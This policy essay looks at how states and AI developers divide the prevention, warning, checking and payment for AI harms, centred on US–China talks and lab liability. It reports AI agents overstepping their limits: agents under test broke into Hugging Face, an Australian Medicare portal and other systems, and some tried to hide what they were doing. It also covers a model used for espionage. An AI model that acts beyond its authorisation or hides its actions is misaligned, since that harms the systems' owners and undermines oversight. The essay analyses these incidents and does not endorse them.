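# Dividing responsibility for AI risk between states and developers: international co-operation on external threats and accountability for internal risks

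## What is being divided, and between whom

Private companies build most advanced artificial intelligence, which can do harm across borders. Governments and companies therefore have to settle who prevents the harm, who raises the alarm, who inspects and who pays. In the autumn of 2026 the United States government said it would work with China against dangers that both countries face, such as AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that escape human control, and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. It would leave the dangers that arise inside AI laboratories to the laboratories themselves, which would have to answer for the damage they caused.

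Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, made most of the statements on both parts, giving his answer piecemeal in testimony, interviews and a speech. He leads the talks with China. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior administration official who thought it made sense to have him in that position, and cites unnamed sources who say the private sector trusts him.

### What Bessent said from May to November

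Co-operation on external threats is the older part. On 14 May, during a summit in Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors, such as criminal gangs, from exploiting the most powerful models. According to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also said that Beijing was interested because it knew the United States was ahead.

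On 15 September, Bessent discussed the companies' responsibility before the House Financial Services Committee (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked what the administration was doing for AI safety. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Bessent answered that his department had worked on it continuously since the release of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic whose cyber abilities had brought bank chiefs to the Treasury in April. He then asked members of both houses not even to consider exempting AI laboratories from liability, saying that safety was surest when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

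A day later, on 16 September, he returned to the subject of China in a statement to the news site Axios. He said that the United States was open to discussions "on avoiding shared risks", and that he expected them to cover both closed models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

Bessent met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that chip export controls were left out. On Monday Bessent discussed both co-operation with China and the companies' responsibility in an interview on CNBC. The meeting had lasted twelve hours, according to Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek account of the interview, and he hoped the two sides could agree on the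 chief dangers: uncontrolled agents, non-state actors in cyberspace, and non-state actors with biological weapons. He was blunter about the companies than he had been in Congress. Pringle (2026), in *Scott Bessent*, quotes him as saying that the government could not absolve the laboratories and take the responsibility on itself. He held OpenAI's management responsible when agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

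He kept to this position through the autumn. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," he told Axios in a 3 October interview, adding that he thought the laboratories now agreed. He also said that government reviews of new models were voluntary, but Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that the administration reserved the right to step in if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. The laboratories therefore have the first responsibility for their own risks, and the government has kept an undefined power to overrule them.

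By November the talks with China had become a little more concrete. On 10 November, in remarks for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents, which Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on in September. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

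Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by "SI" ("super intelligence", the administration's name for AI). That promise goes beyond the September list of shared dangers because it concerns the two states' own armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the promise.

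### External threats and internal risks

Two labels make the split in these statements easier to handle. They are shorthand for it, and no official vocabulary.

An *external threat* is a danger that reaches a state from outside its control. It may be hostile use of AI by another state or a non-state group, or an uncontrolled system from abroad. An *internal risk* is a danger that arises from how a developer trains, tests, secures, runs or releases its systems.

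One of these definitions takes a state's standpoint and the other a company's, so the same event can satisfy both. If an agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a hospital in Shanghai, it is an internal risk of the company that ran the test and an external threat to the hospital and the government there. Bessent included uncontrolled agents on his list for He Lifeng and, in the same interview, held OpenAI's management responsible for the conduct of the company's agents. The two parts of his answer overlap, though they do not contradict each other.

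Much of the difficulty arises because AI is a *dual-use technology*, one with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in banking software can help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them. Bessent's own department uses this capability for defence through Gold Eagle, a clearing house it runs with the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to co-ordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. A government that banned such models would lose their defensive uses as well as the harmful ones.

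### Four parties and four jobs

Any such arrangement involves four kinds of party. The *developer* builds and runs the system, and is called a frontier developer if it trains the most capable general-purpose models. The *home state* is the state whose laws the developer works under. An *affected state* is one where damage occurs or could occur. An *international body* may oversee the other parties, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material, but AI has no equivalent body with powers of inspection.

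The work that these parties have to share out comes down to four jobs:

- *Prevent*: take the measures that keep the harm from happening, from securing a model against theft to keeping it away from people who would misuse it.
- *Warn*: tell those in danger, quickly, when something has gone wrong.
- *Check*: find out whether whoever promised to prevent harm or to give warning is in fact doing so.
- *Pay*: make good the damage afterwards.

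Bessent's statements and the voluntary accord Trump reached with technology executives at the end of September specify most, but not all, of what is being divided and between whom.

| Job | External threats | Internal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Washington and Beijing, by a shared protocol against misuse by non-state groups; each state by its own defences | The developer |
| Warn | Washington and Beijing, by a direct channel | Nobody named |
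| Check | The two governments exchange testing methods, but neither inspects the other | Voluntary government reviews; outside auditors under the accord |
| Pay | Nobody named | The developer, with no exemption |

Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped agent only if the company that lost it has told Washington, so the channel between the states depends on each requiring its companies to report escapes, a duty Bessent has not described. He has also left open who pays for harm from external threats. If a gang attacked American hospitals with a Chinese open-weight model, the principle that creators are liable would seem to make the Chinese developer responsible. But Bessent stated that principle to Congress as a rule for American laboratories, and he did not say how a hospital in Ohio would collect from a company in Beijing.

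"Responsibility" also has two legal meanings, which Bessent's remarks conflate. Under *state responsibility*, a state that breaches its international obligations must stop the breach and repair the harm to the other state. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for damage, which here mainly companies owe to the people they harm. If an American company's AI agent wrecked the computers of the port of Rotterdam, the port might sue the company. Whether the Netherlands also had a claim against the United States would depend largely on what the US government itself had done or failed to do. When Bessent says that the government will not take responsibility for the laboratories, he is refusing to shield them from lawsuits or take on their liability. That refusal cannot release the United States from its obligations to other countries.

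### Who wants what

The administration's case rests first on incentives. A company that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it, and it knows its own systems better than any official does. That reason would weaken if the government took over the burden. Bessent also distrusts rules that the largest laboratories help to write. He told the House committee that "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to suit themselves, would stop innovation, and he asked for more open-source models from American developers as a counterweight. He also regards the lead over China as a safety matter in itself. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes him as saying that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports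 that by November he was telling CNBC that strong American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump has been less consistent than Bessent about this division of labour. In mid-September he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. When he met technology executives at the end of the month, he favoured self-regulation with outside auditors, and with the Justice Department and the FBI enforcing existing law, according to an Egyptian report, Elbalad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*. At about the same time he said that he did not want an AI safety deal with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he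 and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

The incentive argument is a good one for accidents of ordinary size. It is much weaker for the example Bessent chose on CNBC, in which a laboratory announces a 10% chance of an extinction-level event and asks to be relieved of liability. His refusal is understandable, but liability alone gives a company too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, because it can lose no more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

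The heads of several laboratories say they accept duties but cannot carry them out alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Amodei wanted the government to help co-ordinate safety standards worldwide and make them legally binding. He also wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which Bessent saw as an attempt to escape liability. Altman told *Fortune* it would be "insane" not to change how companies work and how governments put guardrails around the technology.

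Bessent replies that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want". Each of them can individually, but this does not address the worry that a company that slows down will lose its place to one that does not. Bessent has the same worry about countries, telling Axios, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." If the reasoning is sound for the United States, it is hard to see why it should fail for Anthropic. He could answer that companies are subject to a higher law and states are not, but he would then need a law that binds all the companies at once, which is roughly what Amodei asked for.

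China offers to co-operate on AI risks but opposes any slowdown. In the week of the House hearing, its Foreign Ministry called for open and inclusive development, objected to the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Xi has consistently favoured talks. According to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. A slowdown agreed while American laboratories lead might well keep China in second place. Washington is also trying to keep it there through chip restrictions, which the Commerce Department tightened again on 16 November, three days before the summit. The Chinese account of the summit promised more co-operation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces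 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

Beijing may also define an external threat differently from Washington. In September China's spy chief warned that AI could serve "cognitive" warfare against the government and endanger political stability. An American official who says "shared risks" means rogue agents and pathogens, and would be unlikely to include uncensored information. Bessent believes that Beijing has recently begun to fear its own open-weight models too. He cites an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. His account of Chinese motives has changed since May, when he attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead.

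Others would give part of the work to an international regulator, an idea that had prominent backers well before 2026. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most powerful systems would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect and to demand audits, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably of such an agency. Supporters argue that a government competing in an AI race is a poor judge of its own companies, and that other countries could suffer from the same accidents but have no part in talks between the United States and China. The United States, which has the leading companies, is unwilling, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Some American politicians would go further than regulation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

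### Why nuclear technology is the usual comparison

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow from nuclear technology, the most common comparison in this field. There is good reason for the comparison, because states have already divided the same four jobs for a dual-use technology whose accidents cross borders. They did so through separate agreements on safety, early warning, inspection and compensation, which differ in whom they bind. One can therefore judge separately whether each would work for AI.

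Caution is warranted because the materials differ. Nuclear inspectors count and weigh uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and detectable by instruments. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and its developer cannot recall it once it is public. Bessent described the consequence on 3 October, when he said that users anywhere in the world can import, without guardrails, Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as the American ones.

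## Sorting a danger as external or internal

One event can be both an internal risk and an external threat, so the two labels work better as separate findings about the same event than as mutually exclusive categories. The first finding is which developer, if any, gave rise to the event, and the second is which states it reached from outside. Three questions are usually enough to settle both.

- *Origin*: who built the system, and who was running it?
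- *Intent*: did a person mean the harm?
- *Place*: where did the harm fall?

A danger's origin identifies the developer and therefore its home state. If the harm resulted from how the developer handled the system, the event is an internal risk of that developer. The danger's location shows which other states it reached.

Intent matters most in deciding how to respond. If a gang or a foreign army intended the harm, police, intelligence agencies and diplomats have an opponent to act against. If nobody intended it, the developer is usually the only party that can explain what happened and stop it from happening again. Considering intent also prevents mistakes that would come from sorting dangers by location alone. A Chicago gang that uses AI against a Chicago hospital crosses no border, but it counts as an external threat because it is a non-state actor outside the government's control.

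### How others sort the same dangers

According to VOA, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divides the incidents that the United States and China might discuss into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. This sorts incidents by intent alone, which is sensible for a hotline, because a government that hears of a break-in will first want to know whether somebody is attacking it. But the first category covers only research, so a commercial agent that goes wrong while doing ordinary work for a customer fits neither. The first category also groups an accident that damages only the laboratory with one that damages a Chinese bank, although Beijing would care about the bank and might never hear of the other.

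The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which first appeared in January 2025, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both failures in everyday use and loss of control over a system, so the case of the customer's agent belongs in this group. Systemic risks are the slow effects of many people using AI at once, such as large-scale job losses or dependence on a few companies. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) uses a very similar split between misuse, accidental and structural risks. One indirect effect it describes is that the open release of very capable models could change how countries compete in military AI.

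The three questions, about origin, intent and place, are meant for incidents. They are little help in classifying effects like these, which nobody in particular causes, which have no date and which occur everywhere. It is better to admit this than to stretch the questions to fit. Bessent's division does not cover these effects either, since there is nothing to report through an emergency channel and no obvious company to sue.

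Definitions of misuse can also leave out some attacks by states. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. An army that attacks with a system built for attacking is using it as its creators intended, so the attack falls outside this definition. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers such cases by listing "harm by design" beside misuse, both under intentional harm. For the state under attack, the threat is external whether or not the system's maker approved.

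Sometimes a danger cannot be sorted as external or internal because nobody knows its origin. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud, and he lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Boulanin and colleagues note that nobody firmly established Russia's direct involvement in making it. The place was obvious and the intent nearly so, but without knowing the origin, Slovakia could not say whether it had faced another state, a non-state actor or a local prankster.

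### Accidents that look like attacks

In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. It could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company contained the attack, contacted law enforcement and published what it knew on 16 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

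The intruder came from OpenAI, which had been testing the cyber skills of several models with fewer safeguards than its public products. A research model for internal use only did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

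Some outside evidence supports this account. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files with one another. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The inspection was still small for an event of this size, and it took place on the premises of the company under investigation.

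OpenAI is an American company, and its agents harmed another American company. The breach was therefore an internal risk of OpenAI and, on the published facts, not an external threat to any other country.

Intent is harder to judge. OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Yet the agents kept at the break-in for days. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they tried to hide what they were doing, and in one log OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". One could argue about whether the agents intended anything, but the sorting question is about people, because courts, police and diplomats can only deal with people and their organisations, and by that test nobody meant the harm.

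That doesn't make OpenAI blameless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents break the rules by reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how much this mattered. Asking whether harm was intended doesn't establish whether an accident resulted from carelessness.

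Between its own announcement on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July, Hugging Face knew where the harm had fallen but not who had caused it. As far as it could tell, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service had sent the agents, so it was right to report a crime. When OpenAI came forward, the attack became what Sisson would call a research accident, though nothing about the break-in itself had changed. If the victim had been a ministry in Beijing, Chinese officials might have spent those five days wondering whether the United States was attacking them.

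Anthropic and Google had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini got into multiple systems without permission, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report. The AFP report names neither Anthropic's three organisations nor the owners of the systems that Gemini entered. Both cases were internal risks of the companies, but without the victims' names, a reader cannot tell whether they were also external threats to anyone. Gemini is also a consumer product, so it does not fit well in a category of research accidents.

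### Accidents that cross a border

The clearest case of an event with both labels, external and internal, happened a month before the Hugging Face breach, although the public learned of it much later. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

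| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past test and training runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
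| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw is real. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public. |

The warning came twelve weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after OpenAI knew of it, which is very late by the standard of nuclear accident treaties. Australia caused part of the delay, because the email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

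The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and a spokesperson described what it did access as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared to have been normal. By October, however, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

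OpenAI was the first to discover the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. He calls it accidental in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

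The Medicare breach was both an internal risk of OpenAI, because the agent was under evaluation and lacked the usual safeguards, and an external threat to Australia, because a system from abroad entered a government computer without permission. Australia directed its response to the external threat at the company. Albanese complained to Sam Altman. On 10 November he announced that Australia would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, set up a regulator that could impose penalties, and consider changing the criminal law for serious misconduct, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The bill is due in 2027. Albanese's plan does not depend on whether the United States itself owes Australia anything, which is a separate legal question.

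Australia has some leverage over OpenAI because the company is helping to build a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. A poorer country where OpenAI had no such plans would find it harder to make the company listen, and might have to complain to the US government.

The Medicare incident was not isolated. Earlier in the year a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. By October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more. Kwon said that the search would go back to November 2025. A company's log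 files may therefore still contain evidence of some external threats from 2026 that the victims do not know about.

### Attacks with somebody else's model

The agents in these cases acted without anyone's orders, but in a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people chose the targets and the company's model, Claude, carried out most of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it. According to the company, the group tried to get into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

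The danger had two origins, because the system came from the United States and its users, if Anthropic is right, worked for China. For the countries with targets on the list, it was clearly an external threat. It was also a risk internal to Anthropic, because the company ran the service the spies used and was the first to detect them.

The campaign also shows that an external threat is not always a *shared* one. Bessent's list for He Lifeng contained only dangers that Washington and Beijing might both want to stop. Brookings likewise argues for co-operation against non-state actors, on the grounds that American and Chinese laboratories build nearly all the top models and both countries have infrastructure to protect. This reasoning does not apply to an attack that one of the two governments sponsors. The United States can hardly deal with Chinese state espionage through a joint protocol with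 China, so Anthropic's case is external but not a candidate for co-operation.

Suppose a thief copies the weights (the trained parameters) of an unreleased American model and sells them to a ransom gang, which uses the model to shut down a hospital network in Japan. The gang meant the harm, and Japan faces an external threat. But the gang had the model only because the developer failed to secure the weights, and securing them is a large part of a developer's responsibility. Sisson's categories would cover only the attack, not the theft that made it possible or the company's part in it.

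Suppose that a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, and a criminal group removes its restrictions and uses it against a water company in Brazil. This is again an external threat from a hostile group. The developer's role is harder to judge, because the danger arises partly from its decision to publish the model, but the model neither leaked nor malfunctioned. The developer may have tested the model carefully and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risk. Policy on open-weight models depends largely on whether companies should be the ones to make that judgement. China would face the same external threat if the group used the model against a Chinese city.

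| Case | Origin | Did a person mean the harm? | Where the harm fell | Internal risk of | External threat to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI, in tests | No | An American company | OpenAI | No other state, on the published facts |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, in tests | No | The Australian government | OpenAI | Australia |
| German wiki, 2026 | OpenAI | No sign of it | A German website | OpenAI | Germany, if the site is based there |
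| Anthropic's test breaches, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in tests | No | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic | Depends on who they are |
| Gemini break-ins, 2026 | Google | No sign of it | Multiple systems, owners unnamed | Google | Depends on who the owners are |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's model; a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Yes | About thirty organisations around the world | Anthropic, which ran the service | Each state with a target |
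| Stolen weights (constructed) | An American developer; a ransom gang | Yes | Japanese hospitals | The developer, which failed to secure the weights | Japan |
| Altered open-weight model (constructed) | A Chinese developer; a criminal group | Yes | A Brazilian water company | The developer, in part, through its decision to publish | Brazil |

### Who has to act first

Every row of the table names a developer in the column for internal risks. The label "internal" is arguably too broad to be useful, since any harm from an AI system can be traced to somebody who built it. The developer's share of responsibility varies, from nearly all of it for the Medicare breach to a disputed part for the attack in Brazil, but the labels alone don't measure that share.

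Uncontrolled agents are a more serious problem for Bessent's division of labour because they can be both external and internal risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning between the two governments would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The Medicare breach would have met that description exactly if Medicare were a Chinese scheme. But the breach arose from a company's evaluation, which makes it clearly an internal risk too. If the typical accident of 2026 is a matter for both diplomats and laboratories, a sceptic may fairly doubt that the division separates their responsibilities.

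The rough line between external and internal dangers can still help decide who should act first. When OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the company began shutting down the test runs. No government could have done that, because the agents were running on OpenAI's machines and no government knew about them. Anthropic was in the same position in 2025 with spies who, by its account, worked for a hostile state. They were using its service, so it could lock them out in a way that no foreign ministry could. In both cases the developer had to act first because it controlled the system, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

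With the stolen and the published models the order reverses, because the developer can no longer switch the model off. It can describe what the model is capable of and help with defences, but the police have to find the gang, and governments have to get involved if the gang is in another country. Control can also change hands during an event. If an agent copied itself from a company's computers to rented servers in three countries, the company would have to deal with it at first, and the three governments would have to deal with it later. Those governments would need to hear of it before the copying was finished.

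Sorting by control suggests a slightly different division from Bessent's. While uncontrolled agents are still on a developer's machines, governments can do little except wait for the developer to notify them. In 2026 that wait was often long. Kwon said the delay over Medicare occurred because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he conceded that it would have been better to pass on partial information. Any company worried about legal risk and its reputation has a similar reason to wait. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that, for now, the decision to notify was theirs. Knowing that the developer must act first is of little use to an affected state if the developer can also decide whether to tell it about the danger.

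## Warning other states about a serious incident

*Incident notification*, the duty or practice of telling another state or a regulator promptly about a serious event, usually starts inside the company whose system caused the event. A warning then takes five steps:

1. The developer detects the incident.
2. The developer reports it to its own government.
3. That government judges whether it is serious enough to pass on.
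4. A named office tells the other state.
5. The other state responds.

### Where a warning can fail

Detection is the first weak point. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and Hugging Face published news of its intruder three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. A warning system that relies only on the developer can't warn anyone until the developer notices the incident, so it needs to take reports from victims too.

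The second step has little legal basis in the United States. No general federal statute requires AI developers to report such incidents, and the state laws discussed below direct reports to state offices. China's written rules are stricter. Since November 2025, its cyberspace regulator has required ordinary network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. But the regulator wrote those rules mainly for networks that suffer an incident, and they may not cover a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent breaks into a computer abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other.

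Analysts disagree about where to set that threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Triolo's likely trigger, unauthorised access to websites, is much lower and would cover a breach like the one at Medicare, which Chan's would not. Whoever applies the test also needs to understand the systems, and Triolo thinks this would require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Those officials may have a reason to play down an incident, since their own government wants its companies to stay ahead.

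The fourth step is harder than it sounds. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. A government would need to know in advance who is on duty in the other capital, whether that person can reach a minister at night, and which language to write in. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command-and-control systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

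A state can warn another by telephone only if the other state takes the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, even though the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press wire report carried by ABC News (*Bessent*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented it as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty.

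Accounts of China's first answer to the proposal differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. Stanciuc wrote the same day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and that the official Chinese summary of the meeting did not address the proposal.

In September 2026 the United States and China each announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published a fact sheet on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages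 from both. The Americans wrote "SI incidents" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese wrote "AI incidents" and promised it "in November 2026". Neither passage defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported his view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The article, from a minor outlet, also noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

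The meeting in Shenzhen did not publicly fill these gaps. Xi asked for closer communication and co-ordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese summary included a promise of greater co-operation on AI, and just after the meeting the United States had yet to publish an account, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes. Trump said that he and Xi favoured safety measures on at least a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few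 results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The public record shows that the two presidents have agreed that a channel should exist, but not that they have settled a trigger, contact or deadline for it. Officials may settle these details at a lower level. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within their existing arrangements for trade talks. In September, China's Commerce Ministry also described the first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations and named He and Bessent as the leads, according to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

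Placing the dialogue under trade is convenient because the trade teams already know each other and had just held their eighth round of talks. But it also ties a safety channel to the most contentious part of the relationship. In August 2022, Beijing suspended several military dialogues with the United States, including talks on safety at sea, because it objected to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It could also suspend an AI channel over chip controls.

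The military talks have since recovered and are further along than the AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers from both navies met in the week of the Shenzhen summit to review how they had applied their agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The officers in Shanghai could compare a year of incidents with written rules, which the AI negotiators do not have.

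Other countries have no place in the channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough for governing AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. The foreign government whose computers OpenAI's agent is known to have entered in June was Australia's, and it would not have been informed under anything agreed so far.

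### The hotline and the accidents agreement

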